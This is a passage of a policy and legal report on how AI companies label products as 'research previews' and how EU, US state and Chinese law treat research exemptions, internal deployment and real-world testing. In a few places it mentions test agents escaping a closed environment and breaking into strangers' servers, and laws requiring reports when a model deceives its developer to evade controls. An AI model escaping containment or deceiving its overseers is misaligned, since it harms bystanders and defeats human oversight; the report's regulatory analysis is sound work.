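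The Coast Guard blamed the implosion mainly on OceanGate's failures in engineering, testing and maintenance. The research label did not cause it, and Titan escaped inspection partly because it operated on the high seas. But the company had used its earlier submersibles to build a business on paying passengers without passing a passenger-vessel inspection. In a separate investigation, the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the small-passenger-vessel rules had "enabled OceanGate's operation of the Titan in an unsafe manner", according to 6abc's *NTSB's final report on implosion of Titan submersible headed to Titanic wreckage*. HSToday's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation Releases Report on Titan Submersible Disaster* reports that the Coast Guard's investigators recommended restricting research designations for submersibles and applying federal and international requirements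 to every scientific or commercial dive.

The Miami office had already found a condition that worked, which was enrollment in an oceanography course. An officer can check that far more easily than whether a wealthy tourist is also interested in the sea.

Neither the whaling nor OceanGate's passenger business was strictly avoision, because both failed the first criterion. The Court found that Japan had broken the treaty, and the Coast Guard concluded that OceanGate's passenger operations were illegal. Yew and colleagues also mention defendants who tried and failed to stretch a research defence in US patent law to cover work that made them money. Existing rules may therefore be enough to defeat a false research claim once somebody looks closely at the facts, but that scrutiny can come late. JARPA II had run for more than eight years before the judgment, and the Coast Guard's investigators reported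 only after five people had died.

### Applying the Court's test to an AI preview

No court has applied the whaling test to an AI preview, but its main elements are easy to adapt. A regulator could ask whether the company had stated a research question, chosen as many users as it needed to answer that question and no more, set an end date, and published a result.

Anthropic's 2025 browser pilot does fairly well on the first two, because the company was trying to reduce a measured failure rate and limited the number of testers. OpenAI said it released ChatGPT to get feedback, but that reason would apply to almost any new product, and a regulator couldn't use it to work out how many users the research needed.

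OpenAI could reply that only mass use reveals very rare faults. But to rely on that argument under the Court's test, it would have to name the faults it was looking for and show that somebody was checking for them. Charging for a preview would not disqualify it, any more than selling whale meat disqualified Japan's programme. OpenAI would be open to objection if it let in more people than the research needed because they brought in revenue.

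A company could say that a preview will end on a set date, when attacks succeed less often than a stated rate, or when it has collected a given number of conversations. Without any such endpoint, a preview can go on indefinitely while people use it as an ordinary product. The research label is also a poor guide to whether a company publishes its results. OpenAI, for example, published its study of simulated deployment even though the conversations came from everyday use of ChatGPT.

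The comparison with whaling is unfair to AI companies in one respect. Every extra whale in the sample was killed, whereas an extra chatbot user usually comes to no harm and may benefit. A large sample matters more when a preview can spend money, send messages or otherwise affect bystanders, so a regulator would have reason to apply the test more strictly to an agent than to a chatbot.

### Can a label with no legal effect be a loophole?

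The companies' best reply is that the research label has no legal effect, so it can't exempt them from any rules. Bizzaro and Napolitano's reading of the AI Act supports this. They argue that the research exemption ends once a developer sells or licenses a system, passes it to external users, or uses it in a real environment with real data. A public preview would therefore not be exempt, whatever it was called. Its provider would have the same duties as the provider of any similar product, and critics would have to show that the provider had breached them.

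This is a strong answer to the claim that previews are legally exempt, but OceanGate's history shows that a label with no legal force can still lower what officials and customers expect of a seller. "Mission specialist" wasn't a legal category, but the term helped OceanGate because it made customers sound like the scientific personnel that a research vessel may carry. Some officials were more willing than others to accept that. The waivers that customers signed also called Titan "experimental", a word with no official meaning for commercial vessels under US rules. Similarly, Google released a model it called "experimental" without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests and limits, and some medical products labelled "research use only" have ended up in clinics.

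The companies can also argue that research is still research when someone hopes to profit from it. The Court agreed in principle, and drug companies routinely run trials for profit. Bizzaro and Napolitano think the line between commercial and non-commercial research is outdated, and a rule that disqualified every project with a business partner would exclude much of the university work the exemption is supposed to protect. The better objection is to research that is too large for its stated purpose or that exposes people unnecessarily.

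The exemption may be most useful to a company that releases nothing. If it develops a powerful system and uses it only for its own scientific research, it has a much better claim to "sole purpose" than a company with a public preview. Fewer outsiders may also be able to notice if the research turns into something else.

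## What the EU AI Act exempts as research

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It has two research exclusions in Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, and a third in its definition of a general-purpose AI model. The EU's July 2026 amendments changed the rules on testing but left both exclusions in Article 2 unchanged, as the law firm Osborne Clarke shows in its marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

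### Research with a system, and research on one

Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models, including their output, if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which someone builds them and puts them into service. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service.

In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) explains that Article 2(6) covers systems that people use to do research, while Article 2(8) covers the work of building a system. To study how brain, body and environment produce behaviour, Google DeepMind and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute built a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies. That model is a good candidate for Article 2(6). Engineers testing next year's chatbot would rely on Article 2(8), which also covers commercial work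 but stops applying once the company releases the chatbot.

Neither paragraph makes the exclusion depend on who might be harmed. However, the exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulation.

Under Article 3(63), a model used for "research, development or prototyping" before it reaches the market is also not a general-purpose AI model. Even so, a developer that plans to release a very large model in the EU should expect some duties during development. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed 10^25 arithmetic operations, the level at which the Act presumes a "systemic risk". The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that this duty may arise before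 training is complete, and that the Commission counts a model's life from its first large training run.

Two recitals in the Act's preamble add detail to the research exemption. Recital 25, which the AI Act Explorer website reproduces, distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. It also keeps ordinary AI systems under the Act when researchers use them, so a chatbot is not exempt just because a chemist uses it for research. Recital 109 is broader and would exempt people who "develop or use" general-purpose models for scientific research from the duties of model providers. Read literally, it could cover a company that built a model to sell and then used it for science. Pistillo rejects that reading because Article 2(6) requires both the development and the use to be for science, and a recital cannot change an article.

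### What counts as scientific

The Act doesn't define scientific research or product-oriented research. Pistillo, who works at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, looks to REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, which draws a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research means experiments or analysis done under controlled conditions using less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research means scientific work related to developing a product or further developing a substance, which can take place in a pilot plant or even in full-scale production.

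Pistillo takes two criteria from this, scale and purpose. Scientific research would probably include small experiments on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to study the fault. So would much of the work on how a model's internal computations produce its answers. OpenAI did some of this work with models built much like GPT-2, which was obsolete as a product. Finding a way to use the company's chips more efficiently, or a training method that fixes weaknesses in its current systems, would be product research.

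Scale is a doubtful guide to what counts as research, as Pistillo acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous, but it is not product development. EU data protection law doesn't mention scale either. Under its recital on research, the term should be read broadly to include technological development, applied research and privately funded research. Pistillo cites Michèle Finck's *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* (2025) among works that compare the AI Act with that law instead of with REACH. The choice of comparison matters a good deal to companies, because much of an AI laboratory's work would qualify as "technological development", far more than would qualify as small, controlled experiments unconnected with a product.

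A purpose test can't prevent the leakage that Yew and colleagues worried about, because research can begin with an honest purpose and still end up in a product. For example, a team with no product in mind may discover a new way for models to learn, and the company may then build its next model on it.

The phrase "controlled conditions" may be the most useful part of the comparison. The EU's chemicals agency says this means having measures in place to minimise or control the exposure of people and the environment. An inspector could check for those measures. But Article 2(6) contains no such condition. The nearest thing is Recital 25, which says researchers should follow recognised ethical and professional standards. A court could interpret "scientific" as requiring containment, but that would add a good deal to the text. As it stands, a system built purely for science could be exempt even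 if the experiment put outsiders at risk.

### A coding agent used only inside the company

Suppose an AI company gives its engineers an unreleased agent that writes software. The agent's purpose is to help build products, so Article 2(6) doesn't apply. Article 2(8) protects the company while it develops and tests the agent, but only until it puts the agent into service. The Act defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". Giving the agent to engineers in Dublin seems to fit that definition if the company meant its engineers to use it.

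Pistillo also reaches the same result in other ways. The Act covers "deployers" located in the EU, meaning organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. The definition does not require the system to come from someone else. The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used within it. A company that ran the agent only in San Francisco might therefore fall under the Act if it sent the results to staff in Europe. If nothing reached Europe, these arguments would not apply.

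The model inside the agent is harder to bring under the Act. Article 2 covers systems that a provider places on the market or puts into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Pistillo considers reading that phrase to include use within the provider's own business, but admits that this would erase most of the difference between the two terms. Recital 97 provides a better argument, because it treats a provider's model as placed on the market if the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

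A company has two good replies. The first is that Pistillo seems inconsistent in letting Recital 97 widen a duty while refusing to let Recital 109 widen an exemption. Pistillo would answer that EU courts use recitals to interpret articles, and that Recital 97 clarifies the phrase "placed on the market". That is reasonable, but the drafters left "putting into service" out of the rule for models, and a court might conclude that they did so deliberately.

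The other reply is that, under Recital 97 itself, the model duties do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. An agent that sorts the company's expense claims would probably qualify, but one that writes and repairs the code behind a chatbot with millions of users probably would not. An agent that helps to train the next model is a less clear case, since the company could argue that the next model is not yet a product.

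Pistillo also argues from the Act's aims that, if internal models fell outside the Act, it could apply to a modest specialised system in a company's office but not to the company's most powerful general-purpose model. Pistillo cites a May 2026 estimate by the testing organisation METR that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. With a gap that short, most internal models would soon come under the Act anyway, so the argument matters most for a model that the company never intends to release.

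If the Act covered the coding agent, the full set of high-risk duties wouldn't apply to it, because writing software is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Coverage would mainly affect the model. If the model posed a systemic risk, the company would have to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Pistillo calls the question of coverage open, and it will probably stay open until a court or the Commission deals with a real case. Even then, the company could say that its engineers were still testing the agent. Engineers who look for an agent's faults by giving it real work are testing and using it at the same time, and Article 2(8) doesn't specify when testing becomes use.

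### A public research preview

A public preview is much easier to classify. The Act defines "placing on the market" as first making a system or model available on the EU market, and "making available" as supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Neither definition depends on how finished the product is or what the company calls it.

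The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this definition to AI products. According to the examples listed by Freshfields, a company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available through a programming interface, a cloud service, a public download, a phone app, or a chatbot on a website. If the guidelines and the Act had applied when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT, the model behind it would have been on the market from the first day Europeans could use it.

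The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. To win a challenge in court, a company would have to persuade the judges that a free service is not commercial even when it advertises the company's paid ones, which is difficult because the Act includes the words "free of charge".

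Restricting access to a preview doesn't obviously exempt it either. The definition sets no minimum number of customers, so a gated preview offered through a cloud service would reach the EU market if one of the chosen firms used it there. A company could make a better case for exempting a test with a dozen unpaid testers who work under a confidentiality agreement and help finish the product. None of the examples Freshfields lists resembles that arrangement, which could reasonably count as development. Anthropic's browser pilot, with 1,000 paying subscribers, would be harder to defend as development, at least for any testers in Europe.

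Once a preview is on the market, its provider must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the largest models must also assess risks and report incidents. The Act doesn't require a provider to cap the number of users, set an end date or get anyone's consent, so it doesn't regulate the preview as an experiment on its users.

### A university model published openly

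The Commission's list also includes public repositories, so a university that uploads a language model to one faces the uncertainty that Wernick and Meding described.

Most academics can avoid the Act's rules for general-purpose models without relying on the research exemption, because their models are too small. As a rough guide, the European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose only if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 operations, about what developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. Researchers who adapt somebody else's model, as many do, become the provider of the adapted model only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A doctoral student who adjusts a large open model on a university's machines will rarely use that much.

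A well-funded laboratory might exceed these limits, and then its choice of licence matters. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some of the paperwork, unless the model poses a systemic risk. But Freshfields reports that, under the guidelines, a licence that allows only research or non-commercial use does not qualify as open-source. Wernick and Meding advise researchers to state that their models are for scientific research. A laboratory that did this by limiting its licence to research could strengthen its claim to the science exclusion but lose the open-source relief it would need if the claim failed.

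The laboratory may not have to give up both protections. Under the guidelines, an open-source licence can forbid uses that seriously threaten public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restriction is proportionate and does not discriminate. The laboratory could forbid such uses in the licence and describe the model's scientific purpose elsewhere, without making research a condition of use. It would still need a copyright policy and a summary of the model's training data, because open-source providers are not exempt from those requirements.

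### Testing a high-risk system on real people

For high-risk systems, the Act replaces the exclusion with a conditional exemption. Article 60 lets a provider test such a system outside the laboratory before release, without the test counting as placing the system on the market. The article originally covered the uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets credit. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, extended it to AI in products covered by the EU rules listed in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices.

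AI Act Explorer's *Article 60* sets out the conditions, starting with a written testing plan. The plan must describe the test's aims, methods, location, duration and participants, and how the provider will monitor it. A national market surveillance authority must approve the plan. If it doesn't answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The provider must also register the test in an EU database, though tests for policing and border control go into a section closed to the public.

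A test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The provider can extend it by another six months by notifying the authority and explaining why, without a second approval. Qualified people must oversee the test, and the provider must protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability. Inspectors may arrive unannounced. The provider must report any serious incident and reduce the danger at once, or suspend or end the test if it can't. The provider is liable under ordinary EU and national law for any damage.

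Participants must give informed consent. Under Article 61, the provider must tell them what the test is for, how long it will last, what inconvenience it may cause and how to have the system's decisions reversed. It must record their consent and give them a copy. They can leave at any time without giving a reason and ask the provider to delete their data immediately. The police may test without consent only if asking for it would make the test impossible and neither the test nor its outcome harms the people involved.

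These conditions are far stricter than any that apply to a preview, but only some of them protect bystanders. The Act defines a "subject" of testing as a person who participates in it, and only subjects have the rights to consent and withdraw. Everyone benefits from the time limits, the oversight, the incident reports, and the requirement that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions.

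That rule works well for software that only gives advice, since a recruiter can ignore a test system's ranking and read the applications again. It fits badly with an agent that takes actions, because nobody can recall an email that has been read or restore a deleted file that had no backup. If authorities apply the rule strictly, a provider would have to make such an agent ask permission before every consequential step, and so couldn't test how the agent behaves on its own.

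The timetable also makes Article 60 less attractive, because for now companies can gain an advantage by skipping the test. The new testing provisions took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. But the European Union postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by then is exempt from those duties until its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Testing a system under Article 60 doesn't count as placing it on the market. A company that sells a hiring system in the autumn of 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design under lighter rules, while a rival that spends those months testing its system on consenting volunteers would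 have to comply in full when it launches.

### Vehicles, aircraft and machinery

Cars, aircraft, trains and ships have their own EU safety laws, listed in Section B of Annex I, and most of the AI Act doesn't apply to them directly. In 2026 the EU moved machinery into the same group. Article 60a, added that year, lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in these products. Before allowing them, a state must adopt a testing framework and notify the Commission.

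The framework must include most of the conditions in Article 60, such as consent, oversight, the time limit and incident reports. A testing plan agreed between the provider and the authority replaces the 30-day rule, so the authority's silence does not seem to count as approval. Tests must also comply with existing safety laws for each kind of product, except where those laws would prevent the testing that Article 60a is meant to allow.

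The list of conditions stops just before the requirement that outcomes be reversible, probably because nobody can undo a car's decision to brake on a motorway. The framework must instead ensure "a high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights, and each state decides what that requires. A mistake in these tests can kill a passer-by, but nobody has to seek the consent of other people on the road, because they are not "subjects" of the test.

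### What a general-purpose model can use

Both articles cover only high-risk systems, so neither helps the developer of a general-purpose model. The Act has no supervised testing route for the model itself.

The nearest substitute is a regulatory sandbox, where companies can develop and test AI systems for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities. Each EU country must have at least one running by August 2027, alone or jointly with others. The 2026 amendments also allow the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, to set up an EU-wide sandbox open to systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A new version of ChatGPT or Claude would fit that description, and the sandbox could include tests on real users.

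But the AI Office "may" set up this sandbox; it doesn't have to. Smaller companies would get priority, and the plan would cover only the product built on the model, not the model's other uses. OpenAI would not be entitled to try a new model on 1,000 consenting Europeans under official supervision. It could keep the model inside the company or place it on the market.

This may matter less than it would for a drug company. A general-purpose model needs no approval before release, so a developer can complete its paperwork and risk assessment and then start with a small group. But the Act gives the developer no reason to start small. Article 60 relieves companies of other duties if they accept limits on a test, but the Act offers no similar exchange for general-purpose models.

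### An agent tested in a closed environment

Finally, suppose a company tests an agent on simulated websites and computers, cut off from the internet. This is the clearest case for the Article 2(8) exemption, because the company hasn't released the agent and the test takes place in a simulation.

The exclusion is harder to apply when an agent escapes, as happened in the cases that prompted the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic. A company loses the exclusion if it tests a system in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary test of the system for its intended purpose, run by the provider outside the laboratory to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. Read literally, this definition doesn't cover an accidental escape, because the company didn't plan a test. The exclusion could therefore still apply when an uncontrolled agent reaches strangers,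 even though a careful trial on volunteers would fall outside it.

A regulator would have other arguments. Article 2(8) requires research to comply with other EU law, so data protection rules still apply. The exclusion also covers only work done before release. If the company built the agent on a model it already sells in Europe, it already has a provider's duties for that model, which for the largest models include tracking and reporting serious incidents. The company's position would be strongest if both the agent and the model were new, though it would then be least able to predict how they behave.

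## What laws in the United States and China exempt

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU AI Act. The closest equivalents are California and New York laws on the most powerful models, and neither exempts a company's research as a category. Both impose duties on developers from the start of training, but developers do not have to publish a report on a model until they "deploy" it. A company that persuades a regulator that its preview is not deployment therefore gains less than it would in Europe.

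### When a preview counts as deployment

California's SB 53 passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The law's text, as copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as to "make a frontier model available to a third party" to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" does not count as deployment.

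New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definition, word for word. The state passed the act in 2025 and later rewrote it, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes whole provisions that New York copied from California. The governor signed the new version in March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

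Both laws cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. Neither law covers a model trained with less, however capable it is. The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A company that deploys a new frontier model must publish a transparency report that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and any part outsiders played in them. The company can publish the report on the day it releases the model, and nobody has to approve the report.

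Suppose a large developer gives a new model to 1,000 people outside the company. If it hires them to attack the model, tells them what to try and reads their reports, it is giving access for evaluation and has not deployed the model. If they are subscribers who use the model for their own work and can click a feedback button, the developer has almost certainly deployed it. The small number of users would not exempt the developer, because neither law sets a minimum number of users for deployment.

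A preview is hard to classify when subscribers use it for their own work while the company studies every session. The company's main purpose may be evaluation, but the users' is not, and the definition doesn't specify whose purpose counts. Because the developer does the "making available", the definition more naturally refers to the developer's purpose. That reading favours the company, but evaluation must still be the "primary" purpose. A regulator could check that with the questions drawn from the whaling case, such as how many users the evaluation needed.

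A company that won that argument would only delay its transparency report. It would still have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large developer would still have to follow its published safety framework. Companies often publish the information anyway. For example, OpenAI released a system card, which summarizes a model's tests and safeguards, with its limited preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026. Both laws accept a system card as a transparency report if it contains the required information.

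These duties also apply to models rather than products. Anthropic's browser pilot gave an existing model new powers over a user's computer, which made the model much riskier to use. Under either law, a pilot like that would require a new report only if the company had substantially modified the model.

### Universities and deliberate misbehaviour

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they are engaging in academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power to the state's researchers. A company that works with one of these universities is not itself exempt. SB 53's definitions and duties include no similar exemption, though few universities could afford to train a model large enough to fall under it.

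Both laws also make an exception for safety research. A developer must normally report a model that deceives it to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but not if the deception happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Without that exception, researchers who tested for deception would have to file a report whenever they found it.

The other reportable incidents are very serious. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but a risk qualifies only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If a test agent broke into a stranger's server and copied some files, the developer might not have to report it under either law, unless the agent had also deceived the developer.

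### Use inside the company

The European coding agent was hard to classify because the AI Act doesn't make clear when internal testing becomes use. California and New York regulate internal use directly. A large developer's framework must cover how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also review its risk assessments before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". It must send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of internal risks, normally every three months.

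Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call these the most explicit attempts to deal with internal use among the laws and proposals they examined, but still find three gaps.

The first problem is that neither state defines "extensively", so a company can't tell whether the word refers to the number of employees using a model, the hours it runs, or how much the business relies on it. Companies also still have to publish reports only when they release a model externally, so the public may learn nothing about a model that a company uses only internally.

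The second gap is that a model can change between disclosures. A company might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on internal code and connecting it to more tools. By March the model may be able to do far more, though no single change was large. The company itself decides which changes are substantial enough to require new disclosures, and a quarterly summary may describe a system that has already changed.

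Finally, the states receive companies' summaries rather than the underlying test results, and have no independent way to check the summaries. When a company releases a model, customers and outside researchers soon find some of its faults, but nobody outside the company sees a model used only by staff. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site.

New York's 2026 amendment did not close these gaps. Kwon and Casper published in January, before the governor signed it, but the section numbers and deadlines they cite match the amended text. The law still leaves "extensively" undefined, lets companies set their own criteria for substantial changes, and calls only for summaries. Unlike California, New York requires large developers to register with the state every two years. The state can use registration to learn which companies to watch, but not which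 models they run internally. California protects employees who report safety concerns, and Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in New York.

New York may be able to fix some of this without another statute. The office that administers RAISE can write rules to implement it and consider requiring more reports, so it could probably define "extensively." California's Department of Technology must review several of SB 53's definitions every year, but the list doesn't include "deploy" or extensive internal use.

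A precise definition would also have drawbacks. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that a broad rule could burden ordinary experiments, while a narrow one would be easy to avoid. A limit of 500 employees, for example, would encourage a company to stay just below it. A test based on what a model can access, such as production servers or the code that trains its successor, would be harder to game and more closely tied to the danger.

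### A preview at the government's request

When the federal government became involved in the release of GPT-5.6, it had an executive order but no comparable law. President Trump signed the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and could work with the government to choose those partners. The order ruled out using its section on the framework to create a mandatory licence or permit.

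OpenAI's limited preview began on 26 June, before the framework existed. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's science office, according to Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*, which drew on reporting by The Information. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also called Sam Altman to advise against even a staggered launch until other agencies had approved it.

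OpenAI first gave access to about 20 companies, which it did not name. It had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but not that the government would have to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with officials, whose technical abilities he called "impressive".

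Accounts of the government's role differ. Altman wrote in a staff memo obtained by The Information that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI described a milder process in which it shared names and the government gave feedback. The White House later said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*.

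OpenAI could formally have refused. The law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the order contains no penalty for opting out and no power to delay or block a release. But earlier that month the Commerce Department had used export law to stop foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using two of Anthropic's models without a licence. Anthropic took both models offline. OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an instruction after seeing this happen to its main competitor.

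This makes the GPT-5.6 preview different from one that a company chooses to run. When Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April, it picked the users and could decide when to admit more. OpenAI needed the government's agreement on who could take part, and it could not safely end the preview while officials still had concerns. OpenAI used the time to find out whether its safeguards blocked legitimate work, which is research on a product, while the government wanted to keep hacking tools away from criminals and hostile states.

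An official check has an advantage over a company's own because the company earns money by releasing the model, but outsiders can't judge this one. The government published no criteria for choosing customers, and a company left off the list had no way to appeal. Outsiders also can't tell which of OpenAI's "many changes" made the model safer. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, calls the emerging system "voluntary" in name only and notes that Congress never explicitly authorised it, though some members have since proposed bills to regulate frontier models.

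The administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

### Sandboxes and Utah's prescription renewals

Some states offer something more formal, a regulatory sandbox agreement that relaxes particular rules on terms the company knows before it starts.

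Utah created an AI policy office in 2024 that can make such agreements. In January 2026 the state announced one with Doctronic, a health company. A licensed clinician normally has to authorise a prescription renewal, but the agreement lets Doctronic's AI system renew prescriptions for patients in Utah without a doctor deciding each case.

The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI system handles that class alone. The system must pass uncertain cases to a doctor, and the company carries malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

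The early evidence was encouraging but indirect. Doctronic told the state that its system's treatment plans had matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Renewing a prescription is a different task, in which the main danger is missing a reason to stop or change a drug, such as a new pregnancy or an interaction with another medicine. Matching doctors' plans also doesn't prove that the system's plans were correct.

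The 250 checked renewals are a better test, but a small one. By the formula used earlier for rare faults, they have a 95% chance of revealing an error that occurs in 1.2% of renewals, but only about a 39% chance of revealing one that occurs in 0.2%. The check can therefore catch frequent errors, but reviewers will find rarer ones only if they keep checking renewals after the system starts working alone.

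Utah's arrangement suits this product because the people most at risk are patients who chose to use it, and the list of drugs limits the harm a mistake can do. It would protect people less well from an agent that acts on the open internet, because most of the people at risk would never have dealt with the company. Utah also can't waive federal law.

Texas opened a similar scheme in 2026 that allows tests of up to 36 months and requires quarterly reports to the state. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let companies ask the White House's science office for two-year waivers of federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total.

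### What a warning does in court

Most previews come with a notice that the system may make mistakes. No sandbox or statute gives this notice legal force, but a court can consider it when someone sues.

The best-known American case is *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from the group. Riehl soon found that this was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

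Riehl had seen notices that ChatGPT could be wrong, and during the conversation he had received a reply that it could not open the document he linked to. Partly because of these warnings, the judge concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. The judge also counted OpenAI's warnings and its work to reduce errors as evidence that the company had not been careless.

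OpenAI had other defences besides its warning, however. Walters had suffered no financial loss and could not show that OpenAI was at fault. The ruling would therefore be a weak precedent for a company whose only defence was a warning, and because it comes from a state trial court, it does not bind other judges. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, held Air Canada responsible when its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds, even though the correct policy appeared elsewhere on the airline's website.

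Walters had not used ChatGPT or agreed to its terms, yet a warning shown to someone else helped defeat his claim. That makes sense in defamation, which depends on what the reader believed. It would make much less sense if an agent deleted a stranger's files, because the files would be gone whatever the agent's user had read. California's pending suit against OpenAI over a break-in by its test agents may show how a court treats that kind of harm.

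### China's test of public service

China's rules depend on whether the public can use a system. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. The measures exempt companies, universities and other organizations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the public. An earlier draft also covered research and development, but regulators narrowed it before the measures took effect.

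This is a scope exclusion, but unlike the EU's exclusion for science, it doesn't depend on the developer's motive. A company can build a model for profit and let its engineers use it every day without falling under the measures. A university that opens a chatbot to the public is covered, even if it only wants data for a paper. If the service could influence public opinion, its provider must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

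A preview for 1,000 outside testers is again the difficult case, because the measures don't define "the public". The term probably covers testers recruited through an open waiting list but not a few engineers at a partner company. Baidu, a Chinese search company, released its chatbot Ernie Bot by invitation in March 2023, before the measures existed, and opened it to everyone at the end of August, after they took effect. A company that released a chatbot by invitation now would have to decide whether the people it invited were members of the public.

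The measures also reduce the problem of research ending up in products. A company that offers a public service must have trained its model on data from lawful sources, even if the training took place during the research stage.

The Chinese rule, though, measures exposure only by who receives a service. An agent that a company runs for itself can message strangers or break into their computers without offering them a service. The generative AI measures would not apply to what the agent did, though other Chinese laws could, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data.

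## Who AI research previews have reached, and what went wrong

Few laws limit how many people may join an AI preview, so companies have mostly chosen the number themselves. They have let in anything from about 20 firms to everyone with an internet connection. The table covers seven well-known previews; a dash means no reliable information is available.

| Preview, start and label | Who could join | Price | Users | Safety documents at launch | What followed |
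|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022, "research preview" | Anyone in a supported country | Free | About 100 million a month by January 2023 | List of limitations in the announcement | Paid plan from February 2023; free version continued |
| Operator, January 2025, "research preview" | US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro | $200 a month | — | System card | OpenAI built it into ChatGPT agent in July 2025 |
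| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025, "experimental" | Anyone, within days | Free | Open to hundreds of millions | None; short model card after 22 days | "Preview" label from April 2025; general release in June |
| Claude in Chrome, August 2025, "research preview" | Max subscribers from a waiting list | $100 to $200 a month | 1,000 at first | Results of attack tests | Beta from November 2025; general release in 2026 |
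| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026, "gated research preview" | Organisations that Anthropic chose | Paid, with up to $100 million in credits | Large firms and more than 40 other organisations | System card | About 150 more organisations from June 2026 |
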